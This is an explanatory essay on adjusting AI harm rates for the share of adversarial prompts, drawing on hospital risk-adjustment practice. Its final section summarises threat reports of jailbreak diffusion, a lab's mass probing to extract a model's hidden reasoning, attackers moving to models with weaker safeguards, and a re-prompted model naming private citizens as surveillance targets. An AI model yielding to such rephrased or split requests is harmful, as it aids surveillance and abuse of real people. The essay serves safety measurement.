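# Adjusting AI harm rates for the share of adversarial prompts

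## Harm rates, attack traffic and the two possible errors

A harm rate is the number of harmful outputs an AI system produces over a stated period, divided by some measure of how much people used it. For example, a chatbot might have a harm rate of 30 harmful replies per 100,000 prompts in March. Companies that run chatbots track these rates to learn whether a new model behaves worse than its predecessor, or whether a model already in use has started to get worse.

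A model's harm rate depends on what people send as well as on how the model responds. Some people send prompts designed to extract harmful output, and the number who do so rises and falls, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the model. Hospitals have had a similar problem for much longer, since their death rates depend on how sick the patients are as well as on how good the care is. Health statisticians account for this with a method called risk adjustment. The same method could be applied to AI, but attackers may pick a model because it is weak, which makes the adjustment difficult.

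### What the harms are divided by

Developers usually estimate harm rates by sampling. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe how OpenAI does this. It draws a random sample of conversations, has another language model grade the assistant's last reply in each against a list of harm categories, and counts the hits. In a sample of 100,000, one hit is a rate of 0.001%, and a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of showing up at least once. The measurements included the company's safeguards, meaning everything besides the model that prevents harmful output, such as input and output filters, so the rates describe the deployed system rather than the model alone.

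Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, graded about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from two weeks of March 2026. They found unsafe help on self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, hateful content in 39.0 and disallowed sexual content in 110.2.

The same model produced hateful content in 5.7% of its answers on Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had made models misbehave before. That is 5,700 per 100,000, nearly 150 times the rate in ordinary use. Both numbers are correct, but they are measured on different sets of prompts. The two kinds of rate can also move in opposite directions. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate for help with violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on the test but fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 in actual use.

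A rate also depends on whether it is calculated per user or per message. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For signs of psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The per-user rates are thus five and seven times the per-message rates. These figures count signs shown by users, not harmful outputs, but the choice of unit can change harm rates in the same way.

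Some widely quoted figures have no denominator. Booth (2026) reported in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022. AI use also grew greatly over those years, so the count alone doesn't show whether a given amount of use became more dangerous.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial prompt is one written to make a model produce output that its safeguards exist to prevent. The best-known kind is the jailbreak. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a jailbreak prompt into an exploit, the wording that gets past the model's safeguards, and a payload, the harmful request itself. A harmful request without an exploit also counts as adversarial if the sender wants the forbidden output. Intent defines the category, but nobody can read it directly from the text, because a novelist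 and a poisoner could send the same sentence.

The attack share is the fraction of all traffic that consists of adversarial prompts. Because it counts prompts rather than people, it can change abruptly. A single abuse campaign, meaning a coordinated run of adversarial or otherwise prohibited use by one actor, often through many accounts, can raise it substantially. If the attack share triples, there may be three times as many attackers, or one new attacker may be using a script to send prompts.

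The attack success rate is the fraction of adversarial prompts that get harmful output. Published figures vary widely. *Online Harms AI Audit* ran 420 multi-turn attacks against chatbot products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and found that 35% of the attacks ended in fully harmful content. The rate ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system to about two-thirds on the most permissive.

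Anyone who uses an attack success rate to calculate a harm rate has to check what it is a fraction of. Many benchmarks count an attack as successful if any of several attempts at the same goal works, which inflates the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. The model is equally vulnerable in both cases, and the 1% is the right figure for a harm rate per prompt.

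An attack's measured success rate also depends on the grader. For one type of attack, Nguyen and colleagues got a success rate of 96.0% when they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when another language model judged whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer.

An attack success rate depends on both the model and the set of attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate as an estimate of a probability over some distribution of attacks. It argues that two such rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and the measurements are valid. The paper likens a careless comparison to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old. If attackers switch to better methods, the success rate rises even though the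 model hasn't changed. Comparisons of robustness, meaning how well a system withholds harmful output under attack, therefore have to use the same attacks.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the attack share, a the attack success rate, and b the harm rate on ordinary prompts, where a harmful reply is an accident from the user's point of view. The overall harm rate h is then

h = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

This equation holds by definition, as long as all the terms use the same unit and period. Suppose a is 2%, b is 0.01%, and the attack share rises from 1% one month to 3% the next.

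| Per 100,000 prompts | Attack share 1% | Attack share 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmful outputs from them (2%) | 20 | 60 |
| Ordinary prompts | 99,000 | 97,000 |
| Harmful outputs from them (0.01%) | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| All harmful outputs | 29.9 | 69.7 |

The harm rate rises from about 30 to about 70 per 100,000, even though the model responds to each kind of prompt just as it did before. Sampling luck would not explain the rise either, since a random sample of 100,000 prompts with a true rate of 30 would usually produce between 20 and 40 harmful outputs.

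Each extra percentage point of attack share adds (a − b) × 1% to the harm rate, which here is 19.9 harmful outputs per 100,000. How much a surge in attacks raises the harm rate therefore depends on the model's robustness, even if that robustness doesn't change during the surge. For a model with an attack success rate of 0.2%, the same surge would have raised the harm rate from about 12 to about 16 per 100,000.

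A change in the mix can also lower the harm rate without making the model any safer. Suppose the number of adversarial prompts stays at 1,000 while the product's growing popularity doubles ordinary prompts from 99,000 to 198,000. The harm rate drops from 29.9 to 20.0 per 100,000, even though the number of harmful outputs rises from about 30 to about 40.

In practice, harm rates change even when the model does not. When Williams and colleagues tracked ChatGPT's weekly rates, the rate for a typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between that model and its successor. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made during the deployment, such as updates to the model's standing instructions, so it is not a clean measure of shifts in traffic. Still, it is a reason to be wary of attributing a change in the rate to a change in the model.

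### Risk adjustment

Iezzoni's *Getting Started and Defining Terms* defines risk adjustment as accounting for patient-related factors before examining the outcomes of care. Iezzoni asks for four things to be settled first: the outcome, the time frame, the population and the purpose. The choice of time frame mattered in Cleveland in the 1990s. Risk-adjusted death rates in the city's hospitals fell during a programme that published them, but deaths within 30 days of admission did not change significantly, and more patients were dying soon after discharge.

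*Risk Adjustment for Socioeconomic Status or Other Sociodemographic Factors* (2014), a report by the National Quality Forum, which endorses measures of health care performance in the United States, gives the standard example of why rates are adjusted. Nationally, 2% of patients with low or average severity die, as do 3% of severe patients. Severe patients are 20% of the total, so the overall death rate is 2.2%. Hospital unit B has a higher death rate, 2.6%, because 60% of its patients are severe. Within each group, its patients die at exactly the national rate. The difference is due to the unit's case mix, which means the composition of what arrives, to the extent that the party being judged did not cause it.

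Adjustment compares the observed number of harms with the number expected if the baseline rates applied to the cases that actually arrived. Unit B had 400 milder patients and 600 severe ones, so the expected number of deaths is 400 × 2% + 600 × 3% = 26, which equals the observed number. The observed-to-expected ratio is therefore 1, meaning there is no difference after adjustment. CMS's *Risk Adjustment* (2017), an explainer from the agency that runs Medicare, gives the example of a hospital with a ratio of 1.2, whose rate is 20% higher than expected for its mix of patients. Multiplying the ratio by the rate in the reference population gives the adjusted rate.

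The same steps work for prompts. With the first month's rates as the baseline, 2% on adversarial prompts and 0.01% on ordinary ones, the expected number of harmful outputs per 100,000 prompts in the second month is 3,000 × 2% + 97,000 × 0.01% = 69.7. The observed number is also 69.7, so the ratio of observed to expected is 1. The raw rate rises from about 30 to about 70 per 100,000, while the adjusted rate stays at about 30.

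Suppose instead that the attack share had stayed at 1% and the attack success rate had risen from 2% to 6%. The raw rate would again have been about 70, but the expected number would have been only 29.9 and the ratio about 2.3. The adjustment is useful because it distinguishes two situations that look the same on the raw chart.

Adjustment is only as good as the list of factors it adjusts for. Iezzoni recounts a study in which four commercial methods estimated hospital-wide mortality from the same Massachusetts discharge records. For 2006, 28 hospitals had more deaths than expected according to at least one method, and 12 of those had fewer than expected according to another. The calculation is trivial with two kinds of prompt and known rates, but real traffic does not come sorted into kinds with known rates.

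### Two ways to be wrong

An unadjusted rate can make a model look worse when only the number of attackers has changed. A team that sees the rate rise from 30 to 70 might withdraw a good model, then find that the replacement has the same problem because the attackers are still there. Clinicians make a similar complaint whenever someone publishes raw death rates ("Our patients are sicker", as Iezzoni puts it), and sometimes they are right. The error can also cost hospitals money. The NQF report cites a finding that safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients, were more than twice as likely as others to incur high penalties in the first year of a Medicare programme that penalised readmissions.

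Adjusting for attack share can make a model's harm rate look no worse than expected even when the model's own weakness attracted the attacks. Iezzoni quotes the health researcher Patrick Romano on a similar problem in medicine. Poorer patients get less preventive care, so one might adjust a health plan's score for having many of them. Romano argued that if better-designed services could close the gap, the adjustment would "excuse" the plans that never tried to close it. Both were writing about health care, but the concern applies readily to AI. Piet and colleagues describe jailbreaks as spreading by diffusion: people discover one that works and share it, and others then adopt it at scale. Suppose that the attack share rose from 1% to 3% because people learned that attacks on this model succeed 2% of the time, while attacks on its rivals hardly ever do. Every number in the table would stay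 the same, including the observed-to-expected ratio of 1, so the adjustment would attribute the extra 40 harmful outputs to attack traffic even though the model's weakness attracted that traffic.

The ratio can also understate a real decline in safety. Suppose an update raises the attack success rate slightly, from 2% to 2.5%, and attackers notice and triple their share of the traffic. The harm rate nearly triples, from 29.9 to 84.7 per 100,000. The expected rate is 69.7 per 100,000, so the ratio is 1.2, and a reviewer who looks only at that figure would conclude that the model got about 20% worse.

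These explanations are hard to tell apart in real data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tracked a different kind of harm, conversations in which an AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, in more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. The rate rose over the year to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Risky topics became more common, which is a change in case mix, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the mix could not explain the whole increase. The timing roughly matched the release of two new models, though according to the study, new models may themselves change who uses Claude and how. The researchers could not attribute the rise to any single cause.

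That last possibility complicates the adjustment because the model's performance would then partly determine the mix of traffic. The rule in health statistics is to adjust only for what patients bring with them when care begins, such as their age at admission. It is much less clear whether a rise in attack share from 1% to 3% qualifies. That depends on whether the extra attacks would have come anyway or resulted from how the model performed.

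## The clinical rule against adjusting for what care influences

Health statisticians follow this rule because a hospital cannot have caused the traits and illnesses patients already have when they are admitted. Anything that appears after admission might result from the hospital's care, so adjusting for it could excuse harm the hospital caused.

### Present at the start of care

The 2014 NQF report gives an expert panel's guidelines for choosing risk factors. A factor should have a plausible link to the outcome and a measured association with it. It should be more common at some hospitals than at others, because a factor equally common everywhere can't bias a comparison. The data on it should be accurate and hard to game. Two more guidelines concern the hospital's influence. The factor should be present at the start of care, and it should not be a feature of the care itself, such as a treatment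 or the staff's expertise.

The panel accepted that features of care might explain differences in outcomes, and left them out for that reason. If a model predicted every death from staffing levels and treatment choices, it would show no difference between hospitals, even though some were much worse than others.

To decide whether a factor belongs to the patient or to the care, the panel imagined sending the patient to a different hospital. A factor is eligible for adjustment if it would have been the same there. A 70-year-old with diabetes would have been 70 and diabetic anywhere, but a patient whose surgical wound became infected might have avoided the infection elsewhere. This reassignment test follows from how the panel defined a hospital's effect on a patient. The effect is the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome the same patient would have had at another hospital, so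 it includes whatever changes along with the hospital.

The panel gives hand washing as an example of a factor that should not be adjusted for. Hospitals where staff wash their hands less can expect more infections, so hand washing frequency might predict infection rates well. But adjusting for it would compare a careless hospital only with equally careless ones, which would make its infection rate look normal.

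The test applies to each patient individually, regardless of why they came. For example, a surgeon with an excellent reputation may attract the hardest cases. Severity still passes the test, because each of those patients would have arrived just as sick at another surgeon's office.

### Confounders and mediators

The panel drew its reasoning as a causal diagram. One path runs from the hospital's quality to the treatment it gives and then to the patient's outcome, and a performance measure is supposed to capture this path. Other arrows run from the patient's clinical and social characteristics to the outcome, directly and through the treatment, since some patients are harder to treat.

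Those patient characteristics are potential confounders. A confounder differs between the hospitals, affects the outcome and does not result from the performance being judged. A mediator is a factor that the hospital's performance changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Adjusting for confounders removes distortion, but if the adjustment includes a mediator, it also removes part of the effect the measure is meant to find.

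Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients. At both, 10% of patients with a certain infection die, as do 2% of the rest.

| | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the infection | 50 | 150 |
| Deaths among them (10%) | 5 | 15 |
| Patients without it | 950 | 850 |
| Deaths among them (2%) | 19 | 17 |
| All deaths | 24 | 32 |

If the patients arrived with their infections, infection is a confounder, and Hospital Y has sicker patients. Its expected number of deaths, given those patients, is 32, which matches the observed number, so it should be cleared.

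If the patients caught their infections on the wards, infection is a mediator, and Hospital Y's poor hygiene caused eight deaths. The adjustment still gives 32 expected deaths, so the hospital looks no worse than expected. The numbers in the table are the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires knowing when the infections began, which no statistical test on these figures can show.

Adjusting for a mediator hides only the part of the effect that passes through it. If Hospital Y also treated infections badly and lost 14% of its infected patients, it would have 38 deaths against 32 expected. That is about 20% more deaths than expected, but nearly 60% more than Hospital X had.

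The panel warned that adjusting for a factor may bias the result whenever the treatment causes the factor and the factor is associated with the outcome, even if it doesn't cause that outcome. For instance, a high white blood cell count doesn't kill patients, but infections raise it. Adjusting a hospital's death rate for its patients' high counts on the third day would in effect excuse the hospital for infections it gave them.

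Whether to adjust for a diagnosis can depend on when the condition began. CMS's *Risk Adjustment and Risk Stratification in Quality Measurement* (2023) gives the example of kidney failure. Adjusting for it is reasonable when comparing hospital death rates, because many patients have it when they arrive. But adjusting would be wrong for a patient whose kidneys failed after admission because of poor care. A measure therefore needs the dates when conditions began, as well as a list of acceptable diagnoses.

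### Applying the rule to hospital records

*Standards for statistical models used for public reporting of health outcomes* (Krumholz, Brindis and colleagues, 2006), written for the American Heart Association, made this a requirement. It lists seven attributes that a model for public reporting should have, including a reference time. The characteristics used for adjustment must come from before that time, and the outcomes from after it. For a hospital death rate, the natural reference time is admission.

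They also wanted a standard period for counting outcomes. CMS points out that without one, differences in how long hospitals keep their patients can bias the comparison. The Cleveland death rates illustrate this problem.

The reference time was hard to apply to American hospital data. Many risk models rely on insurance claims, and for a long time most claims listed a patient's diagnoses without showing which ones the patient had on arrival. If a claim listed pneumonia, a statistician could not tell whether the patient arrived with it or developed it in the hospital.

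Medicare's designers dealt with this by leaving out doubtful diagnoses. *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims* (Triche, Xin and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule as it stood for models of death within 30 days of admission for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. The models used diagnoses from the hospital stay itself and from the previous 12 months of claims, and treated anything from those 12 months as present before admission. A diagnosis that appeared only on the claim for the current stay counted unless it could plausibly be a complication of care.

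This keeps the measure from excusing bad care, but it discards information about patients. If a patient arrives with a condition that might have been a complication, and no doctor recorded it in the previous year, the hospital gets no allowance for it. That probably disadvantages hospitals whose patients rarely see a doctor. The NQF panel raised a similar concern about disadvantaged patients, whose less complete medical records can make them look healthier than they are.

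A better solution is to record when each condition arose. In 2007, CMS ordered most hospitals to mark each diagnosis on a claim to show whether the patient had it at admission. California had collected this information earlier, which let researchers measure how much the distinction matters.

### What happens when complications count as case mix

*Accuracy of Hospital Report Cards Based on Administrative Data* (2006) used 648,866 California admissions from 1998 to 2000 for heart attack, stroke and five kinds of surgery or other procedure. The study built two risk models for each group of patients. One adjusted only for secondary diagnoses present at admission, and the other for all secondary diagnoses, including those that arose later. The study then compared the hospitals that each model identified as low performers.

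Of the hospitals that the first model rated poor at coronary bypass surgery, 40% were no longer rated poor when the model also adjusted for later diagnoses. The share was also 40% for hip replacement, and 33% for both heart attack and coronary angioplasty, a procedure to open blocked arteries. These percentages cover only the low-rated hospitals, which are the ones a report card is meant to find.

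The second model also made the opposite error, since half of the hospitals it rated as poor at bypass surgery were not poor according to the first. This makes sense because the ratings are relative, so an undeserved allowance for hospitals with many complications makes those with few look worse. The choice of model made little difference for stroke and for repair of the abdominal aorta, so the size of the problem depends on the condition.

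*Impact of the present-on-admission indicator on hospital quality measurement* (2008) covers a larger set of 2.07 million California admissions from the same years. The researchers ran standard software from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, first on all diagnosis codes and then on only those for pre-existing conditions. Among hospitals rated high-quality for bypass surgery on all codes, 94% dropped to intermediate or low quality when later diagnoses were excluded. For stroke, the condition with the smallest change, the figure was 27%. Of the hospitals rated low-quality on pre-existing conditions alone, between 25% and 76%, depending on the condition or procedure, had been rated intermediate on all codes.

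Both studies treat the version based on pre-existing conditions as the better one. That is reasonable given the causal argument, but it depends on hospitals having marked the timing correctly. The 2006 paper called for more validation of the marks before anyone based report cards on them.

Triche and colleagues studied the opposite problem of how much Medicare's models lost by leaving out every doubtful diagnosis. They used national claims from July 2015 to June 2018, including 491,366 heart attack admissions and more than a million each for heart failure and pneumonia. They compared the existing models with versions that included a doubtful diagnosis if the hospital had marked it as present on admission.

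The new models accounted for more illness at admission. For pneumonia deaths, the average number of recorded risk conditions per patient rose from 8.1 to 9.3. Predictions also improved on the usual measure, the C statistic. This is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, and 0.5 is equivalent to chance. The C statistic rose from 0.728 to 0.774 for heart attack, from 0.720 to 0.743 for pneumonia and from 0.684 to 0.694 for heart failure.

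Hospital rankings also changed somewhat. Excluding small rural "critical access" hospitals, about 27% of hospitals moved into a different fifth of the ranking for heart attack deaths, 29% for pneumonia and 17% for heart failure. Almost all of them moved to an adjacent fifth. In the same team's comparison of readmission rates, fewer than 10% moved to a different fifth.

Better predictions do not prove that the comparison is fairer. Complications predict death, so the predictions would also improve if hospitals marked some of their own complications as pre-existing. Triche and colleagues did not check the marks against medical records. They cite one earlier study in which the marks agreed with a records review in 74.3% of cases, and an Australian one in which agreement was 93.4%.

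Even an official list of conditions that need no mark can include some that result from hospital care. In *Comparative Effectiveness of New Approaches to Improve Mortality Risk Models*, clinicians reviewed the diagnosis codes that CMS exempted from marking and removed those with significant potential to reflect complications, including the code for palliative care. Some patients are already receiving palliative care when they enter hospital, but others may need it because treatment there went wrong.

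CMS is still revising these models. Starting with payments for fiscal year 2027, its measure of deaths after stroke will adjust for individual diagnosis codes instead of broad groups of conditions (Quality Reporting Center, 2026). The individual codes may describe patients better, but they don't show when a condition began.

### Social risk, the hard case

Income passes the reassignment test because a poor patient would be just as poor at another hospital. Hospitals don't determine their patients' education either. Poor patients also tend to have worse outcomes, so by the reasoning so far, income looks like an ordinary confounder that hospital comparisons should adjust for.

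Yet NQF had long had a policy against adjusting for socioeconomic status or race. It preferred stratifying measures by these factors, which means reporting a separate rate for each group. When the panel proposed to drop the ban, NQF received more public comments than on any previous project.

Opponents of adjustment pointed out that income may affect how well a hospital treats someone. In the panel's own example, clinics consistently skip homeless patients when they screen for high blood pressure, so more of those patients have uncontrolled blood pressure. Homelessness came before the care, so it passes the timing rule, but here it affects blood pressure by leading to worse care. Adjusting for homelessness would make the results of that neglect look normal for homeless patients. The panel accepted that such neglect, if widespread, could be reason enough not to adjust.

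The same result can arise less blatantly, when hospitals in poor areas have less money or doctors guess at what a patient can afford and prescribe accordingly. Hospitals can reduce the effects of poverty by providing interpreters, choosing cheap generic drugs or following up after discharge. Critics feared that adjustment would conceal the difference between hospitals that do these things and those that don't.

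They also objected that "expected" deaths among the poor sounded like a lower standard. The panel replied that the word is a technical term, meaning roughly the average outcome for similar patients, and does not imply that the average is acceptable. This reply explains the statistics well but is weaker on incentives, since a hospital rated "as expected" may feel little pressure to improve. The panel acknowledged that there was no evidence on whether adjustment reduces hospitals' motivation.

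The panel cited work by Asch and colleagues, who found that the quality of care differed little by patients' income, and that Black and Hispanic patients received slightly better care than white patients. The gap between the care patients received and the best care was much larger. If that pattern were typical, adjusting for income would hide little bad care. But the panel noted that results often differ by measure and by type of provider, so one study can't show how much adjustment would hide for every measure.

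Supporters of adjustment argued that raw scores penalize those who treat the poor, as the early Medicare readmission penalties did, and that patients suffer as a result. The panel said that doctors and hospitals could avoid poor patients to protect their scores, that payments could move from poor areas to rich ones, and that patients and insurers who consult the scores could go elsewhere, taking more money with them. It cited some evidence for the first effect, a study in which publishing surgeons' death rates for bypass surgery without adjusting for race reduced minority patients' access to the operation.

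Both sides worried about care for the poor, but they disagreed about whether hospitals would do more harm by avoiding poor patients if scores were unadjusted or by neglecting them if scores were adjusted. Most of the panel thought avoidance was the greater danger.

### When poor patients go to worse hospitals

Suppose income has no effect on survival, but most poor patients go to a bad hospital. The good hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of them poor, and 2% of its patients die. The bad hospital also has 1,000 patients, 900 of them poor, and 4% of its patients die. Across the two hospitals, 3.8% of poor patients die, compared with 2.2% of the others, so poverty appears to increase the risk of death.

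If an analyst adjusts using those overall rates, the bad hospital has about 36 expected deaths and 40 observed, and the good hospital has about 24 expected and 20 observed. The ratios of observed to expected deaths are 1.10 and 0.85. The bad hospital's death rate is twice the good hospital's, but after adjustment it appears to be only about 1.3 times as high, because the analyst has treated part of the bad hospital's poor performance as an effect of poverty.

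The solution is to estimate the effect of income by comparing poor and better-off patients within the same hospital. In this example, there is no difference between them at either hospital, so there is nothing to adjust for and the full gap remains. A statistical model can do the same for many hospitals if it includes a separate variable for each one. The panel wanted developers of a measure to check whether disadvantaged patients were concentrated in worse hospitals and to choose their method accordingly.

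This doesn't fix the adjustment if nearly every hospital treats its poor patients worse than its other patients. The gap within hospitals would then be partly a result of bad care, as in the example of homeless patients and blood pressure. Reweighting can't separate the two causes without evidence about the care each group received.

### Compromises

The panel recommended adjusting for social factors when there was both a reason to expect an effect and evidence of one, unless there were grounds to think the adjustment inappropriate. Some outcomes would not qualify, such as infections from a central line, a tube that staff insert into a large vein. There is no good reason to expect poverty to affect the risk of these infections, so a hospital with many of them should get no allowance for having poor patients.

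Developers who adjusted for a social factor would also have to specify how to report results separately for each social group. The panel illustrated why with an invented hospital where 60% of patients have low incomes, compared with 20% nationally. Nationally, 3% of low-income patients die and 2% of the others do. At this hospital, 3.5% of low-income patients die, while the others die at the national rate. Its overall death rate is 2.9%, which falls to 2.45% after adjustment for income. That is still above the national rate of 2.2%, so readers can still see the hospital's own failing. But they need the separate rates to see the national gap between 2% and 3%, because the adjusted rate doesn't show it.

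Separate rates aren't enough on their own either. They divide each hospital's patients into smaller groups, which makes the figures less reliable, and they don't produce the single score that a payment scheme needs. The panel therefore wanted both separate and adjusted rates. Purchasers of care and some consumer representatives remained unconvinced, and NQF's board lifted the ban only for a trial period.

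Another option is to leave the scores unchanged and compare each hospital only with peers that have a similar share of poor patients. In the panel's example, where a higher score is better, one hospital scores 62% in a group that averages 65%. Another scores 59% in a group that has many more poor patients and averages 55%. The second hospital would count as above average and the first as below average, even though the first has the higher score.

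The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) had recommended peer groups for the penalties on hospital readmissions. The choice of comparison matters because the penalties reach most hospitals. Health Policy Alternatives' *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) estimates that 2,832 hospitals, or 83% of those eligible, will be penalised in fiscal 2027. Peer groups can spread penalties more evenly, but they don't show whether a hospital treats its own poor patients worse. Some people also see them as an open admission that hospitals for the poor face a lower standard.

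### Adjust or stratify: the current guidance

CMS now bases the choice between adjusting and stratifying on whether a patient factor is independent of quality. Its *Risk Adjustment and Risk Stratification Overview* describes a factor as independent when clinicians treat patients with and without it the same, but those with it do worse, as often happens with age. The overview recommends adjusting for such factors, and stratifying when patients with the factor also receive different care.

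The 2023 CMS document adds what to do if nobody can observe the factor directly.

| Relation of the patient factor to quality of care | Factor is observable | Factor is not observable |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Risk adjustment | Reliability adjustment, which corrects for bias from small numbers of cases |
| Not independent | Separate rates for patient groups | Comparison within peer groups |

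The CMS framework is stricter than the approach of the NQF panel, which held that a factor present before care could be a candidate for adjustment even if nobody knew how it affected the outcome. Under the CMS framework, someone has to judge whether the factor affects outcomes through the quality of care, which is often the point in dispute. Stratifying has the advantage of not needing that judgement, and it shows the gap whatever the cause.

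Federal advice on social risk has only partly followed the panel. CMS reports that in 2020 the planning and evaluation office of the US health department recommended against adjusting outcome measures for social risk in either public reporting or payment. The office favoured adjusting patients' ratings of their experience for both purposes, and measures of resource use for payment only.

CMS then commissioned more guidance from the National Quality Forum (NQF) because the field still had no consensus on whether or how to adjust for social factors, as NQF's *Technical Guidance Final Report Phase 2* acknowledges. Under the 2022 guidance, developers should at least stratify results by social risk, even if they decide not to adjust for it.

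The question remains open in current policy. CMS's *Risk Adjustment/Stratification Procedures* calls for a separate decision on social risk for each measure. The American Hospital Association reports that CMS, in its hospital payment rule for fiscal 2026, removed the Health Equity Adjustment from the programme that ties part of hospitals' pay to their performance.

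## How a model's robustness changes the attacks it receives

Under the clinical rule, an analyst could adjust for the attack share if the same attacks would have arrived regardless of how well the model performed. But the attacks would often have been different, because attackers learn which models their attacks work on and change what they do after a refusal. Some of these reactions send more attacks to a weak model and others send more to a robust one, so it isn't obvious in advance whether greater robustness will raise or lower the attack share.

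If a model's weakness attracts attacks, the attack share is partly a mediator between weakness and harm, so adjusting for it leaves out some of the harm the weakness caused. If robustness attracts more attacks instead, the same adjustment overstates how much the robustness reduced harm.

Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which developers describe abusers they have caught. These reports provide good evidence that attackers react to a model's robustness, but little indication of how often they do.

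### Attackers copy what works

In 2023 a website called JailbreakChat collected jailbreaks from the public. Users voted a prompt up if it worked and down if it didn't, and the site listed the most popular ones first. The prompts were general-purpose, so a visitor could copy one, insert any harmful request and send it without understanding why it worked. If a popular prompt worked on a model, users were likely to send that model the prompt much more often.

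That is plausible, but the site is weak evidence for it. Piet and colleagues used archived copies of JailbreakChat to build part of their dataset. They had no access to developers' traffic, so they simulated it by drawing jailbreaks in proportion to the votes each had received. This assumes that people send successful jailbreaks more often, so the dataset can't be used to test whether they do.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a more direct case. An AI lab wanted Claude's hidden reasoning, the working the model does before it answers. Anthropic withholds this reasoning partly to stop rivals from training on it. The lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and the vast majority failed. It then launched a larger attack using the few techniques that had worked. If every test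 had failed, the lab would have had no working technique to use in a larger attack.

People also pass methods to one another. A Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual on its surveillance workflow, including a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state. One influence operator was preparing a course. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese AI developers, used the same method to recover Claude's hidden reasoning, although Anthropic doesn't say whether either learned it from the other.

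### Leaving after a refusal

Robustness can lower the attack share if attackers give up or switch models. The clearest case involves Zhipu, another Chinese developer, which wanted to train its own model on leading American models' answers to hacking problems. This is distillation, a standard technique that Anthropic treats as abuse when a rival does it covertly and at scale. Zhipu first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, which has stronger safeguards against hacking requests. According to Anthropic, the safeguards degraded the attack until Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6, another Claude model, and to another American lab's top model, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker".

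This is about the closest the public evidence comes to documenting a motive. But it is one company's account of a competitor, it makes that company's newest safeguards look good, and it doesn't explain how Anthropic knew what the employees were thinking. It still shows why the unit of comparison matters, because Zhipu's move would have lowered the attack share for Fable and raised it for Opus 4.6, leaving part of the problem with Anthropic.

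A second case is more ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who, in October 2025, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused and the user went quiet. At the end of the month the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, and they did not appear to come from its models.

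So the work went ahead after the refusal, but OpenAI doesn't show that another AI model planned it. The wider programme ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines, but it also had hundreds of staff who could have written a plan by hand. The user also kept using ChatGPT, but asked it to edit text instead of planning a smear campaign, and a classifier might well count the editing as ordinary use. The measured attack share could then fall even though the attacker was still a customer.

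Many abusers already use several models, so they can presumably switch easily. But they often divide work among models for reasons unrelated to refusals. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to chat with victims, a smaller model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and a third to make pictures. A fake-news operation in Bangladesh used Claude to write image prompts and probably ran them on another model, because Claude didn't generate images.

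Sometimes the reason for an attacker's choice of model is unknown. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two operations that used ChatGPT even though Chinese models were available and OpenAI doesn't offer the service in China. One of them kept using ChatGPT despite its refusals to write personal attacks on a dissident. OpenAI said it could not determine why the operators had preferred American models.

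Bans might also push abusers to other services. Anthropic found a Kenyan political operation on Claude after OpenAI tipped it off about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI's enforcement may have pushed the operators towards Claude, or they may have used both services all along.

Threat reports probably undercount people who switch to a rival model after one refusal, because such brief attempts give investigators very little to find compared with the long record left by people who stay and argue.

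### Trying again after a refusal

Many attackers do keep trying the same model after it refuses. When Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a Chinese "stability maintenance" operation, the user prompted it again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. A firm selling election manipulation in Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating blander wording. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small tasks across several sessions.

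In these cases, each refusal led people to send more prompts, which they would not have sent if the first prompt had worked. These extra prompts therefore fail the NQF panel's reassignment test.

Suppose 1,000 attackers each stop after succeeding or making 10 attempts, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability a. Each attacker then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − a)¹⁰, so the expected number of successes is 1,000 times that. Dividing this number by a gives the expected number of prompts, because on average a fraction a of prompts succeed.

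| | Weaker model (a = 10%) | More robust model (a = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adversarial prompts | 6,513 | 9,146 |
| Attackers who succeed | 651 | 183 |
| Success rate per prompt | 10% | 2% |
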